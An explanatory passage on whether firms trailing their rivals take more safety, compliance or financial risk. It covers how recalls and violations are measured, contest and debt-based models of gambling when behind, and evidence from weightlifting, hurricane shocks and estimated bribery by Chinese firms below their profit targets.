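# Do firms falling behind competitors deploy riskier technology to catch up?

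## What "falling behind" and "riskier" mean, and how researchers measure them

A firm that is losing ground to its competitors may have a motive to take risks with other people's safety. A car maker might shorten the testing of its next model, a drug maker might skimp on quality control, and an airline might put off maintenance. Economists and management researchers have tried to find out how common such behaviour is, and whether firms that trail their rivals take more risks with safety and the law than firms that are ahead. The same question now applies to companies that build artificial intelligence and to companies that feel pressure to use it.

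Researchers disagree about whether firms that fall behind take more risks, partly because sensible arguments lead to opposite predictions. A firm close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so its owners may gain from a risky bet. Managers who have missed a target look for a fix, and may accept a riskier one than they would in a good year. But people under threat also fall back on what they know, so managers may instead become more careful. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, as studies that seem to contradict one another have often compared different kinds of trailing firm or measured different kinds of risk.

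### Four ways of being behind

In the simplest sense, a firm is behind when it trails its rivals in market share, product quality or profit, and the leader is the firm ahead of the rest. This definition covers only a firm's position, so the fifth-largest airline counts as behind even if its managers are satisfied with its rank.

Managers tend to judge their results against a target, which researchers call the aspiration level. A firm usually sets this target based on its own past results and those of its peers. The shortfall is how far performance falls below the target. A market leader that aimed for a 45% share and got 40% has a shortfall, while a small rival that aimed for 3% and got 4% does not.

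Financial distress is a separate condition, in which a firm may soon be unable to pay its debts. Researchers usually infer it from how much a firm has borrowed or an estimate of how likely it is to default. A firm with a shortfall may have plenty of cash, and a firm that sells more than any competitor may have borrowed so much that one bad year would bankrupt it.

Finally, competition can increase for every firm in a market at once. When new sellers enter and prices drop, the leader comes under pressure too, even though no firm has fallen behind another. Studies of this situation compare markets with many sellers to markets with few, so a finding that safety is worse in crowded markets does not show that the trailing firms are the ones cutting corners.

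### Three kinds of risk

"Riskier" is also ambiguous. Outcome risk is how widely the possible results of a choice, good and bad, vary for the firm itself. Safety risk is the chance that a product or practice harms customers, workers or others who had no part in the decision. Compliance risk is the chance that a firm breaks a law or rule and is caught.

Outcome risk and safety risk can move in opposite directions. A car maker short of money might cancel an expensive new electric model, keep selling its old one, and halve its spending on parts inspections. Its outcome risk would fall because it had dropped a bet that might have made or lost billions, although weaker inspections would add back a small chance of a costly scandal. Its safety risk would rise because more faulty parts would reach the road. An economist who measures risk by swings in investment would therefore call the firm cautious,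 even though its cars had become less safe. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a paper on China and the United States, cites earlier American evidence of a similar pattern, in which heavy debt can lead firms to invest too little and recalls then become more frequent.

Firms in trouble can therefore take fewer risks and be more dangerous in the same year.

### What researchers count

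Researchers measure outcome risk by the volatility of a firm's investments or by how much it stakes on uncertain projects. They measure compliance risk by counting violations, fines and lawsuits, and safety risk by counting accidents, injuries, recalls and sometimes warranty claims. *How Firm Innovativeness and Unexpected Product Reliability Failures Affect Profitability*, for example, uses published warranty data from 482 firms between 2003 and 2013.

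All of these measures have faults. Accidents and injuries are the most direct measures of harm, but serious ones are so rare that a careful firm can have a bad year by chance. Warranty claims include many failures that aren't dangerous. Recorded violations depend on who inspects the firm. George Ball, a recall researcher who used to manage medical device factories, described in The Conversation a study of the ratings that US inspectors give to drug and device plants. The ratings predicted later recalls only when the inspector had never visited the plant before, and even one earlier visit weakened the prediction.

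Recalls are the most important measure of product safety. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medicines. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* defines a recall as an action by a firm to remove a product from the market, on its own initiative, at the FDA's request or on the FDA's order. The agency sorts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means that harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is a remote possibility. Class III means that harm is unlikely, and FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* gives the examples of a wrong expiry date and a minor labelling error. A study that adds up all three classes counts a minor labelling error the same as a contaminated heart drug. According to FDA's *Enforcement Report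 Information and Definitions*, the agency usually assigns the class only after the firm has supplied the information needed to judge the danger.

Firms start nearly all recalls of medical products themselves, as Ball notes, and the FDA cannot order recalls of most drugs. Congress gave it that power during the opioid crisis, but only for controlled substances, as Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* reported. A bill before Congress would extend the power to all drugs, according to PolicyRisk's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026).

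Cars have a different regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and different recall rules. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's guide for owners, a recall is necessary when a vehicle fails a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. A sticking accelerator counts as such a defect, but a broken air conditioner does not. The maker must notify NHTSA and the owners, and must repair the car, replace it or refund the price. Often the repair is an over-the-air software update, so the owner doesn't have to bring the car in. Most car recalls are also voluntary, but only in the sense that the maker acted before NHTSA got involved, since a maker that finds a safety defect is legally required to report it.

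According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment conducted 997 recalls in 2025, and the agency influenced only 123 of them. Those 123 covered 15.8 million of the 31.3 million affected units, an average of about 128,000 units each, compared with about 18,000 for the rest. The agency may go after the big problems, or firms may hold back when a recall would be expensive, and the totals are consistent with either explanation. Counting recalls and counting affected units can also give opposite trends. There were more recalls in 2024 than in 2015 (1,073, compared with 970), but they affected fewer units (35 million, compared with 86 million).

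### Why a recall count can mislead

A recall appears in the records only if a defect exists, somebody finds it, and the firm reports it. Suppose an industry's leader sells products with 100 defects and finds and reports half of them, resulting in 50 recalls. A trailing firm sells products with 150 defects but finds and reports only 30% of them, resulting in 45 recalls. The trailing firm looks safer even though its products have 50% more defects. In this example, it looks safer whenever it finds and reports less than a third of its defects.

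The share of its defects that a firm finds and reports may depend on whether it is behind. If the share were the same for every firm, all the counts would shrink in proportion and comparisons between firms would change little. But a firm that is short of money can save on the tests that reveal defects as well as on the work that prevents them, and it may fear the lost sales more. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis say in *Product Recall*, a review of the marketing research, that managers who feel threatened could start more voluntary recalls or could suppress them so as not to look incompetent, and that the question needs more study. Mendoza College of Business reports signs of suppression among makers of generic drugs under price pressure. Ball, by contrast, mentions a working paper on consumer goods in which new chief executives tend to announce several recalls early on, while people can still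 blame their predecessor. If struggling firms change their chief executives more often, they will have bursts of recalls that are unrelated to how dangerous their products have become.

A car maker's recall count can rise because of regulatory pressure and closer safety checks, not only because its cars are more dangerous. Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, by far the most of any car maker in America and almost twice the previous record of 77, which General Motors set in 2014 (Noble, *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*). But in November 2024 Ford had entered a consent order, a settlement with the regulator, NHTSA. The agency had found that Ford recalled cars with faulty cameras too slowly and gave it inaccurate or incomplete information, which Ford disputed (Fortune, 2024). The order required Ford to review three years of recalls and file new ones where necessary (NHTSA). Ford also doubled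 its safety team over two years, and about 40 of the 2025 recalls were old ones that it reissued to make sure a software fix had been installed.

Meanwhile, Ford's new cars were getting better ratings. Ford rose from 22nd to 11th among brands in the Consumer Reports reliability ranking, and in June 2026 JD Power (2026) placed it first among mass-market brands for initial quality. But initial quality covers only the first 90 days of ownership, whereas a 2025 recall may concern a car built years earlier, and the defects were real. The record year seems mostly to reflect Ford looking harder for defects and reporting more of them, on top of an unknown number of older mistakes. Noble also cites a study of recalls from 1985 to 2016 in which Ford was the least proactive maker in issuing them, so a low count in those years would not have been strong evidence that its cars had few defects.

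### Cause, effect and chosen cases

Even if a researcher counted defects perfectly and found more of them at firms that are behind, that would not show that being behind made those firms careless, because selling defective products can also make a firm fall behind. *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research*, by Li, Bapuji and colleagues, covers 168 articles and lists lost sales and market share among the consequences of a recall. Financial distress also reduces a firm's market share, which deepens the distress. *Bailing on the Car That Was Not Bailed Out*, a study of the Swedish car market, found that Saab's sales fell significantly after the company filed for protection from its creditors, presumably because buyers want a carmaker to be around to honour the warranty.

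Looking only at what happens after a firm falls behind does not fully solve the problem of reverse causation. Astvansh and colleagues list, as a likely generalisation from the research, that recalls in one period make recalls in the next less likely. A firm that had a big recall last year, lost customers over it and then cleaned up its factories would look both behind and safe this year. Reverse causation can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Researchers also have to allow for delay, since a firm may recall a car long after somebody approved the bad part.

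Many trailing firms are also smaller or younger than the leaders, which can affect their recalls regardless of competitive pressure. Young firms have less manufacturing experience, and experience reduces recalls, according to the studies that Li and colleagues collected. A large carmaker with many models tends to have more recalls because more designs can go wrong. Dividing recalls by the number of cars sold overcorrects for this, because one bad design produces one recall whether the firm sold ten thousand of the cars or a million. Careful studies compare firms of similar size, age and product range, or follow the same firm through good and bad years.

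Most arguments about this subject start with famous disasters, which are the weakest evidence. After a crash or a poisoning, investigators go through the company's files and can nearly always find a tight deadline or a worrying rival. Suppose that 15 of the firms in 20 notorious cases were under competitive pressure, and so were 75 of 100 firms that had no disaster. The rate is 75% in both groups, so these cases would not show that pressure makes disasters more likely. The figure for firms without a disaster is nearly always missing.

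Success stories mislead in the opposite direction, by making risk look more profitable than it is. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes this problem in books and press coverage that focus on successful organisations. For example, if 100 firms play safe and earn 5 each, while 100 others gamble and half of them earn 15 and half lose 5 and close down, both groups earn 5 on average. Anyone who studies only the surviving firms will see gamblers earning 15 and conclude that gambling is more profitable, and a manager who is behind may then copy them.

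A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. It is an event that changes the circumstances of some firms but not others, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001 to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and all of them suddenly faced new auditors and a suspicious press. Earlier research and the paper's own checks support the assumption that these companies were no more dishonest than others. If so, any extra fraud that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

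The share of firms caught equals the share that commit fraud times the chance of detection. Dividing the share caught among ordinary firms by the share caught among Andersen's former clients cancels out the share that commit fraud, leaving the ordinary chance of detection divided by the chance under the scrutiny Andersen's former clients faced. Since the chance under scrutiny cannot exceed 100%, the ordinary chance is at most this ratio, which came to about one third. The resulting estimate is that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a likely range of 7% to 14%. Fraud here means alleged misrepresentation, since the companies settled out of court. To compare firms that are behind with leaders, a researcher would still need to know whether the one-third figure holds for both.

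Researchers can also use natural experiments that push some firms behind, or into trouble, through no fault of their own. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 cut the other German car makers' annual sales by 34.6%. The paper is about reputation, not safety, but a shock like that is the starting point a researcher would want, provided the other makers had not cheated in the same way. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) applies this approach to recalls. It uses two outside shocks that drained cash from whole industries, and it also examines firms that happened to have more debt falling due when the financial crisis began. Those firms went on to have more recalls. Bad products had not caused the crisis, so reverse causation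 is a much weaker explanation here than in a plain comparison of firms. However, the result is about financial distress, and a firm can be far behind its rivals without having much debt.

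## Why a firm that is behind may gain from a gamble

Economists have two explanations for why a firm in a bad position might take a bet that a comfortable firm would refuse. The first is that in a contest, a firm gains by finishing ahead of a rival but loses little more by finishing far behind than just behind. The second is that the owners of an indebted company can leave part of any loss to its lenders.

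### A race in which only first place pays

Suppose two firms compete for a market that will go entirely to the one with the better product at the end of the year. One firm is 10 points behind in quality and will lose if it changes nothing. It can instead adopt an untried technology that is equally likely to raise or lower its quality by 12 points. Half the time, it ends up 2 points ahead and wins. The other half, it ends up 22 points behind, which is no worse than losing by 10. The technology does not improve the product on average, but it raises the firm's chance of winning from zero to one half.

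If the leader used the same technology, it would give up a sure win for an even chance of finishing either 22 points ahead or 2 points behind.

The follower would accept a much worse technology than this one, such as one with a 20% chance of gaining 12 points and an 80% chance of losing 30. It would lose 21.6 points on average, but the follower would accept it because a 20% chance of winning is better than none.

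These calculations assume that the other firm stands still. If both firms adopt the original technology and their outcomes are independent, the follower wins only when its version works and the leader's fails, which happens one time in four. A leader that expects the follower to gamble therefore does better to gamble too, raising its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. But if the leader gambles, the follower does better to stand still and hope the leader's gamble fails, so neither firm has one best choice regardless of what the other does.

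This complication comes from the single large jump. Progress in most races consists of many small steps, and their sum roughly follows a bell curve. If the technology's effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, the follower wins 20% of the time when it gambles alone and 28% when both firms gamble. In this case, extra uncertainty from either firm helps the one that is behind, so the leader has no reason to add any.

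Economists have reached the same conclusion in several models of research races. Cabral's *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral presents this as a formal version of the sports fan's intuition that the losing side has nothing to lose. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a two-stage race between two firms. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that take the same effort on average.

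A follower can also gamble by choosing a different technology from the leader's. If it copies the leader, the two firms will mostly succeed or fail together, and the gap will stay the same. Suppose the leader's approach has a 50% chance of working and the only alternative has a 30% chance. If the outcomes are independent, a follower that picks the alternative has a 15% chance of succeeding while the leader fails, which is the result it needs to catch up. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that laggards will accept a less promising path for this reason, and that they fall further behind on average as a result. Someone who later reviewed a laggard's string of poor projects might conclude that bad judgement had put it behind, when in fact being behind had made those projects worth trying.

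### When both firms can choose

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, model two firms that keep making this choice for as long as the race lasts. The state of the race is how far one firm is ahead of the other. Each firm earns more the further ahead it is, between a floor and a ceiling. The firms' choices affect how much the gap swings, but not which way it moves on average. Anderson and Cabral show that there is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would want to change its strategy on its own, in which patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

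A firm gains from risk when the profit it can expect from now on, expressed as a steady yearly amount, is greater than its profit this year. The present value of that expected profit, V, depends on the firm's position in the race, and the equivalent steady yearly amount is rV, where r is the interest rate. If π is the firm's profit this year, then rV = π + ½s²V″. Here s² measures how much the gap between the firms swings, and V″ is the curvature of V, which is positive when a swing in the firm's favour would add more value than an equal swing against it would take away. If rV is greater than π, V″ must be positive, and the firm wants the gap to swing as much as possible. If π is greater, the firm wants the gap to stay where it is. For example, a follower that earns 1 this year, with prospects equivalent to a steady 4, should take risks, while a leader that earns 10, with prospects equivalent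 to a steady 7, should avoid them.

Patience matters because the gap will change a lot over many years. For a very patient firm, the steady equivalent depends little on the current gap, so it lies between the floor and the ceiling. A firm far behind earns less than its steady equivalent, and a firm far ahead earns more. An impatient firm cares mostly about the next few months, so its choice can depend on small irregularities in how profit changes around the current gap.

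The limits on how low or high profit can go matter even more. If every extra point of quality brought the same extra profit, however far ahead or behind the firm was, swings up and down would cancel and no firm would gain from risk. The argument is therefore strongest where the winner takes nearly everything, as in a patent race, and weak where a firm whose market share slips from 8% to 6% loses a quarter of its income.

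Anderson and Cabral also give a simple condition under which both firms take risks while neither is too far ahead, so that one of them soon dominates. The comparison of rV with π suggests how this could happen. Suppose that two evenly matched firms in a price war earn 3 a year each, while a clear leader would earn 10 and a clear follower 1. Breaking the tie gives each firm an even chance of becoming the leader, which is worth about 5.5 a year, so both gamble. If evenly matched firms earned 7 each, neither would gamble. A researcher who compared the two firms in the price war would find no difference in risk between them, even though their rivalry made both gamble.

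### Too far behind to try

In Anderson and Cabral's model, a firm cannot leave the race. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets firms quit and includes risky moves that can be better or worse on average than the safe one. The title refers to the long throw a losing football team tries in the last seconds of a game. Two firms compete for a single prize and pay running costs for as long as they stay in, and a firm that quits cannot come back. Only the firm in front can win, and it may do so at any moment. Each firm chooses between steady progress and a risky move.

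Liu finds that a follower always takes the risky move as long as it stays in the competition, however poor that move is on average. If it played safe, the leader could also play safe, and the gap would never change. The follower would go on paying its costs until it lost, so it would do better to quit. Even a follower willing to gamble quits once the gap is wide enough.

Suppose that the leader wins after five years on average, the interest rate is 5%, and the prize is worth 15 years of a firm's running costs. The risky move is no better or worse on average than steady progress, but it makes a firm's position vary over a year with a standard deviation of about 6 points. In Liu's model, the follower gives up once it is 10 points behind. If the prize is twice as large, it holds on until it is about 15 points behind, so a larger prize keeps firms in the race, and gambling, when they are further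 behind. If the risky move is worse on average, the follower quits sooner, and without any risky move even a slight lead would end the race at once.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues, had already reached that last result. It concludes that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee its lead, and that the follower competes hard only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

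Leaders also gamble in some of Liu's cases. If the risky move is no better on average than steady progress, the leader never takes it. If it is much better, both firms take it because it is a good investment. If it is only somewhat better, a leader that is slightly ahead plays safe, but one whose rival is close to quitting takes the risky move, because a lucky jump would drive the rival out for good and the leader would still be well ahead if the gamble failed.

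### What weightlifters do

Company records rarely show how much risk a manager meant to take, but weightlifting records show how much a lifter meant to take, because lifters must announce each weight before attempting it. A heavier weight is a riskier choice because success is worth more but less likely. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected data on the attempts of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each competition has six stages, and lifters can see their rank after each one.

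Announced weights rose by 1.8 kg from first place to sixth, half the usual increase from one stage to the next. Below sixth place they fell again, and below seventeenth place lifters took no more risk than the athlete in first. Differences in ability do not explain the pattern, even though weaker lifters announce lower weights, because some of the estimates compare the same athlete at different ranks within a single competition. Genakos and Pagliero attribute the decline in the lower ranks to the shrinking chance of catching up, which fits a contest in which competitors gamble when they are a little behind and lose hope when they are far behind. They also found an effect that the models do not include. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first place, perhaps because of the pressure of leading.

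Participants in a laboratory game about an AI race also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), which is about contests that select people on merit, argues that large rewards and long odds increase the incentive to take risks, above all for the weaker competitors.

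All of this is good evidence that people in contests behave roughly as the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about firms, because at a weightlifting championship the prizes are concentrated on the top three places, a failed lift hurts nobody else, and one person makes the decision.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

The explanation based on debt applies even to a firm with no competitors. It starts from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they have invested but are not personally responsible for its debts.

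Suppose a company has assets worth 100. It can keep them safe or put them into a project that has equal odds of turning them into 116 or 80. The project loses 2 on average, but whether it is bad for the owners depends on how much the company owes.

| Debts | Owners' stake if safe | Owners' expected stake if they gamble | Lenders receive if safe | Lenders' expected receipts if owners gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
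| 60 | 40 | 38 | 60 | 60 |
| 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 82 |
| 95 | 5 | 10.5 | 95 | 87.5 |

If the firm owes 60, the lenders are repaid whatever happens. The owners are left with 56 or 20, an average of 38 instead of 40, so they bear the whole expected loss of 2 and should refuse the bet. If the firm owes 95, success leaves the owners with 21 and failure leaves them with nothing. The expected value of their stake rises from 5 to 10.5, while the lenders lose 7.5 on average. The owners gain on average from the bet when debts exceed 84.

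Owners this deep in debt would accept much worse odds. If the project had only a one in four chance of succeeding, it would lose 11 on average, but the owners of the company that owes 95 would still gain slightly on average, with an expected stake of 5.25. Finance researchers call this risk-shifting, or often gambling for resurrection when the company is close to collapse.

Trailing rivals does not by itself give a firm this motive. A small car maker with debts of 60 and assets of 100 has no reason to take the bet, even if it sells fewer cars than anyone else. But losing customers can create the motive over time. If that car maker lost so much business that its assets fell to 63, its owners' stake would be 3. A project with the same percentage gains and losses would then raise their expected stake to about 6.5.

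Lenders know this, so they charge more interest to firms that look likely to gamble, and they write covenants into loan contracts. A covenant is a promise by the borrower, for example to keep its debt below a certain multiple of its earnings. If the firm breaks the promise, the lenders can demand early repayment, and in practice they use that threat to influence how the managers run the firm.

### Evidence from firms in distress

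Economists have predicted risk-shifting since Jensen and Meckling set out the idea in 1976, but for a long time they struggled to find it outside finance. One earlier study, reviewed in *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019), found no sign that companies took more risk when they got into trouble after borrowing heavily. There is much more evidence that banks and investment funds do so.

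Eisdorfer (2008), as Aretz and colleagues report, found an indirect sign of such gambling. When volatility across the economy rose, healthy firms invested less and distressed firms invested more. A healthy firm should usually hold back in uncertain times, since it can wait to see how things turn out before it commits money to a factory it cannot easily sell. The owners of a distressed firm gain from uncertainty, because they keep the gains while creditors bear some of the losses, so they may want to invest sooner. A follow-up study found that the effect came from firms whose distress nobody had yet identified, such as those still meeting their covenants.

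These comparisons are between firms that differ in many ways, so Aretz and colleagues used hurricanes as a natural experiment. A hurricane's path is almost impossible to predict, the damage is severe, and only about half of the firms with significant exposure insure against it. They compared firms struck by a hurricane with firms that were not, and within each group they compared firms already in some distress with healthy ones. Healthy firms have almost nothing to gain from risk-shifting, so subtracting their response should remove most of the hurricane's other effects, such as damage to local demand.

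They measured risk by treating each company as a collection of businesses in different industries. They estimated each industry's risk from the share prices of companies that operate only in that industry, and kept those estimates fixed so that a company's risk score could change only if its managers changed the mix of businesses.

Moderately distressed firms raised their risk by about 1.2 percentage points after a hurricane, compared with about 0.2 points for healthy firms that no hurricane had struck. The 1.2-point increase was larger than over 90% of the changes in the whole sample. Highly distressed firms' risk scores fell slightly, though the drop was too small to distinguish from chance in the simplest comparison.

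The moderately distressed firms had taken on more risk mostly by closing businesses that were safe and had good prospects. Among firms that hurricanes had struck, the moderately distressed were six percentage points more likely to fail within ten years than the highly distressed. Among firms that hurricanes had missed, the moderately distressed were ten points less likely to fail, as expected of firms in less trouble.

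These firms did not build up cash, and they were no more likely than before to take part in a merger or acquisition. This suggests they were not closing or selling their best businesses simply to raise money, which would look like a gamble on paper. The covenants provide a better test. After a hurricane, moderately distressed firms that were keeping their covenants raised their risk, while those that had broken them lowered it. This fits the idea that lenders stop the gambling once they have the power to, and it would also explain why the most distressed firms, which break covenants far more often, did not gamble. Gilje (2016), whom Aretz and colleagues cite, found that oil and gas firms took less risk as their debt burden rose, especially if they had broken a covenant.

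In both the weightlifting and the hurricane data, competitors take more risk as their trouble grows, then less once it is severe. Lifters in twentieth place probably give up because they have little chance of a medal, while managers of a company close to bankruptcy may lose control to a banker overseeing their accounts. A study that sorted competitors only into "ahead" and "behind" would average the gamblers with those who had given up or lost control, and might find no link between falling behind and taking risks.

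### From a bad bet to an unsafe product

All of this evidence concerns outcome risk, the spread of results for the firm itself. In Liu's model, for example, the only payoffs are the prize and the running costs, and a risky move that fails harms nobody. Applying the evidence to safety risk requires further assumptions, which differ between the two explanations.

Debt can lead directly to unsafe products. Suppose the company with assets of 100 can save 2 by skipping some product tests, but this creates a 10% chance of an accident for which it would owe 50 in compensation, an expected cost of 5. With debts of 60, skipping the tests lowers the owners' expected stake from 40 to 37.8. With debts of 95, it raises their stake from 5 to 6.3, because the owners can lose no more than the little they have left. After an accident the company would owe 145 and have only 102, so the lenders and injured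 customers would bear the shortfall. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters a firm less when it has little left to lose, though an insurer or regulator may still make it keep up the tests.

The contest argument predicts unsafe products less often. A firm that is behind needs a move with some chance of a large gain, but skipping tests usually brings a small, certain saving and a small chance of disaster. A saving worth 2 points does not let a firm make up a 10-point gap. Skipping tests might let it catch up if that got its product to market a year before its rival's, whereas a firm already sure of arriving first would have no need to skip them. The argument therefore predicts corner-cutting where caution causes delay and being early is very valuable, as in a race to launch a new drug or aircraft. It gives much less reason to expect a trailing airline to neglect engine maintenance.

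The risk of damaging its reputation makes both kinds of gamble less attractive to a firm. Suppose the follower in the first example is competing for a market worth 100, and a visible failure would also reduce sales of its other products. If the lost sales are worth 30, the gamble is still worth 35 on average (half of 100 minus half of 30). If they are worth 120, the firm loses 10 on average and should accept defeat. A start-up with one product is therefore more likely to gamble than a large company that trails in one of its markets. The deterrent is weaker if the damage spreads to competitors, as it did to the other German car makers after the Volkswagen scandal.

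Finally, the models assume that a firm's managers want what its owners want, which is often untrue. An investor with shares in fifty companies loses little if one of them fails, but that company's chief executive may not find another job as good. In the example with debts of 95, the gamble raises the owners' expected stake by 5.5 but gives the manager an even chance of unemployment, so a manager on a fixed salary would probably refuse it. A manager paid largely in share options, or one who expects to lose the job anyway unless results improve, has reasons to accept. Aretz and colleagues cite two surveys, one of American and one of Dutch companies, in which chief financial officers attached little importance to risk-shifting. They may have understated its importance, since few executives would admit to gambling with their lenders' money, but their answers are also consistent with managers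 having more to fear from a failed bet than shareholders do.

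## Missed targets and managers' search for quick fixes

Economic models of races and debt treat a firm as a single decision-maker that works out its best move. Management researchers study the managers themselves, who rarely have the time or information to do that. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that managers keep to their routines as long as results meet the firm's target, and look for something new when results fall short, which they called problemistic search. This could happen in any firm that has missed a target, even without a winner-take-all prize or lenders who bear the losses.

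Cyert and March thought that managers look for solutions close to the problem and close to what they already do, and stop once they find one that is good enough. Suppose a factory is heading for a profit 2 million below target with three months of the year left. Redesigning the production line would cost money now and pay off in two years, whereas postponing repairs to the machine guards would help at once. Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues argue in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance* that breaking safety and environmental rules can therefore look like a quick and easy fix.

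Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains why managers might accept a risky fix once they have found one. In this theory, people judge results by their distance from a reference point, and each further step away from it matters less to them than the one before. Suppose a firm is heading for a profit of 6 million against a target of 10 million, and a risky fix offers even odds of 10 million or 2 million, which also averages 6 million. Missing the target by 8 million feels less than twice as bad as missing it by 4 million, so a manager who thinks this way would take the even chance of hitting it. If the firm were heading for 14 million and a gamble offered even odds of 10 million or 18 million, the same manager would refuse.

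*Unfinished business* (2023), a review of research on how firms respond to their results, reports that between 58% and 92% of people in the original prospect theory experiments chose as the theory predicts. Prospect theory describes how one person chooses between given options, while Cyert and March explain why an organisation looks for options. Together, they predict that a firm that misses a target will search for solutions and favour fast ones, and that its managers will accept more risk the further they are from the target.

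### Turning accounts into a shortfall

Companies seldom publish all their internal targets, so researchers estimate the aspiration level from company accounts. They usually measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit divided by the value of everything the firm owns. They compare it with the firm's past returns, such as its average over the previous two years, and with the industry average for the same year.

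Suppose a firm earned 7% two years ago, 5% last year and 4% this year, while the average firm in its industry earned 3% this year.

| Comparison | Aspiration level | Gap | Points below | Points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past two years | 6% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Industry average | 3% | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A firm can do worse than it did in the past without doing worse than its peers. Such mixed results are common. In 141 of the 374 cases Wiengarten and colleagues studied, the company was above one benchmark and below the other.

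Researchers then estimate an equation of this form, separately for each benchmark or with both included:

risk = a + b₁ × (points below) + b₂ × (points above)

Points below target are negative numbers, so a negative b₁ means that risk rises as the firm falls further below its target. The equation has separate slopes below and above the target because a single slope can hide a relationship between performance and risk. If firms 4 points below target and firms 4 points above it both broke the rules in 6% of years, while firms exactly on target did so in 2%, a single straight line through the data would be flat, suggesting that performance had nothing to do with rule-breaking. Two slopes would show that rule-breaking rises by one percentage point for each point of distance from the target, in either direction.

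### Bribery below target, research above it

Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, used this method to study which risks firms take above and below their targets. Many earlier studies had predicted that the worst and best performers would take the same kinds of risk, the worst because they needed a solution and the best because they had money to spare. Xu and colleagues argued that a firm with an urgent problem wants something that works fast, such as a bribe, while a successful firm wants to stay ahead and can wait years for research to pay off. They tested this on 9,633 annual observations of 2,224 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2007 and 2013.

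Companies don't report their bribes, so Xu and colleagues used an indirect measure. Chinese companies disclose what they spend on entertainment and travel, and earlier research had found that managers use this account to reimburse bribes with fake or inflated receipts. Xu and colleagues estimated each company's normal spending from its sales, assets, marketing costs, capital intensity and executive pay, and attributed the rest to bribery. They ended their sample in 2013 because a government campaign against corruption led companies to hide these expenses after that. China Railway Construction reported 800 million yuan in such expenses in 2013 and none in 2014.

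Estimated bribery rose as returns fell further below the industry average. It was about 25% lower in a company one standard deviation below the mean on this measure than in a company two standard deviations below. Research spending, as a share of sales, did not change significantly as the shortfall grew. Above the industry average, bribery did not change significantly, while research spending rose by about 10% between one and two standard deviations above the mean. Comparing companies with their own previous year gave the same pattern, but the slope for bribery was about half as steep.

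The 25% difference in bribery grew to 45.5% in provinces with weak legal institutions. The link between shortfalls and bribery disappeared in provinces with strong legal institutions and in industries with little competition. It was stronger among smaller companies, companies not controlled by the state, and companies with younger or newer chief executives.

The percentages exaggerate the effect because average excess spending was close to zero. A further shortfall of 6 percentage points in return on assets (one standard deviation) raised estimated bribery by about 7% of its standard deviation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that excess entertainment spending also includes legal gifts and lobbying. They adjusted for differences between industries, cities and years but did not compare each company only with itself, so bad management might make some companies both unprofitable and corrupt. They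 calculated that bias would have to account for two thirds of the estimate to make it statistically insignificant. Chance or a small distortion is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the calculation does not show that the excess spending was bribery.

These findings suggest that missing a target raises compliance risk more than outcome risk. Companies below target had unremarkable research budgets, even though they may have been bribing officials. The findings do not quite contradict the models of research races, in which the follower picks the riskier project while the leader invests more, because research spending measures how much a company invests, not how risky its projects are. But bribery fits those models poorly, since a bribe to win one contract or permit rarely closes a large gap in technology, and is more consistent with a manager needing a better result by the end of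 the year.

### Shortfalls in the laboratory

A company that misses its target usually also has less money, which makes it hard to tell whether its managers' decisions changed because of the missed target or the lack of money. *Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separated these two causes using both experiments and company data.

The appendix to *Motivation and Ability* describes an experiment in which 200 people with management experience each ran an imaginary firm that had $300,000 and a target of $315,000, $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000. Participants decided what share of the money to put into a risky initiative, and on average they put in more when the target was higher. The share rose between the two lowest targets and between the two highest, but the change between $400,000 and $600,000 was too small to distinguish from chance.

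In another experiment, 200 participants each made decisions for two firms, one slightly below its target and one far below it. Half managed firms with $180,000 and half managed firms with $900,000. On average, participants put 24% into the risky initiative when the shortfall was small and 36% when it was large. The firm's wealth made no difference on its own, although the shortfall had somewhat more effect in the richer firms.

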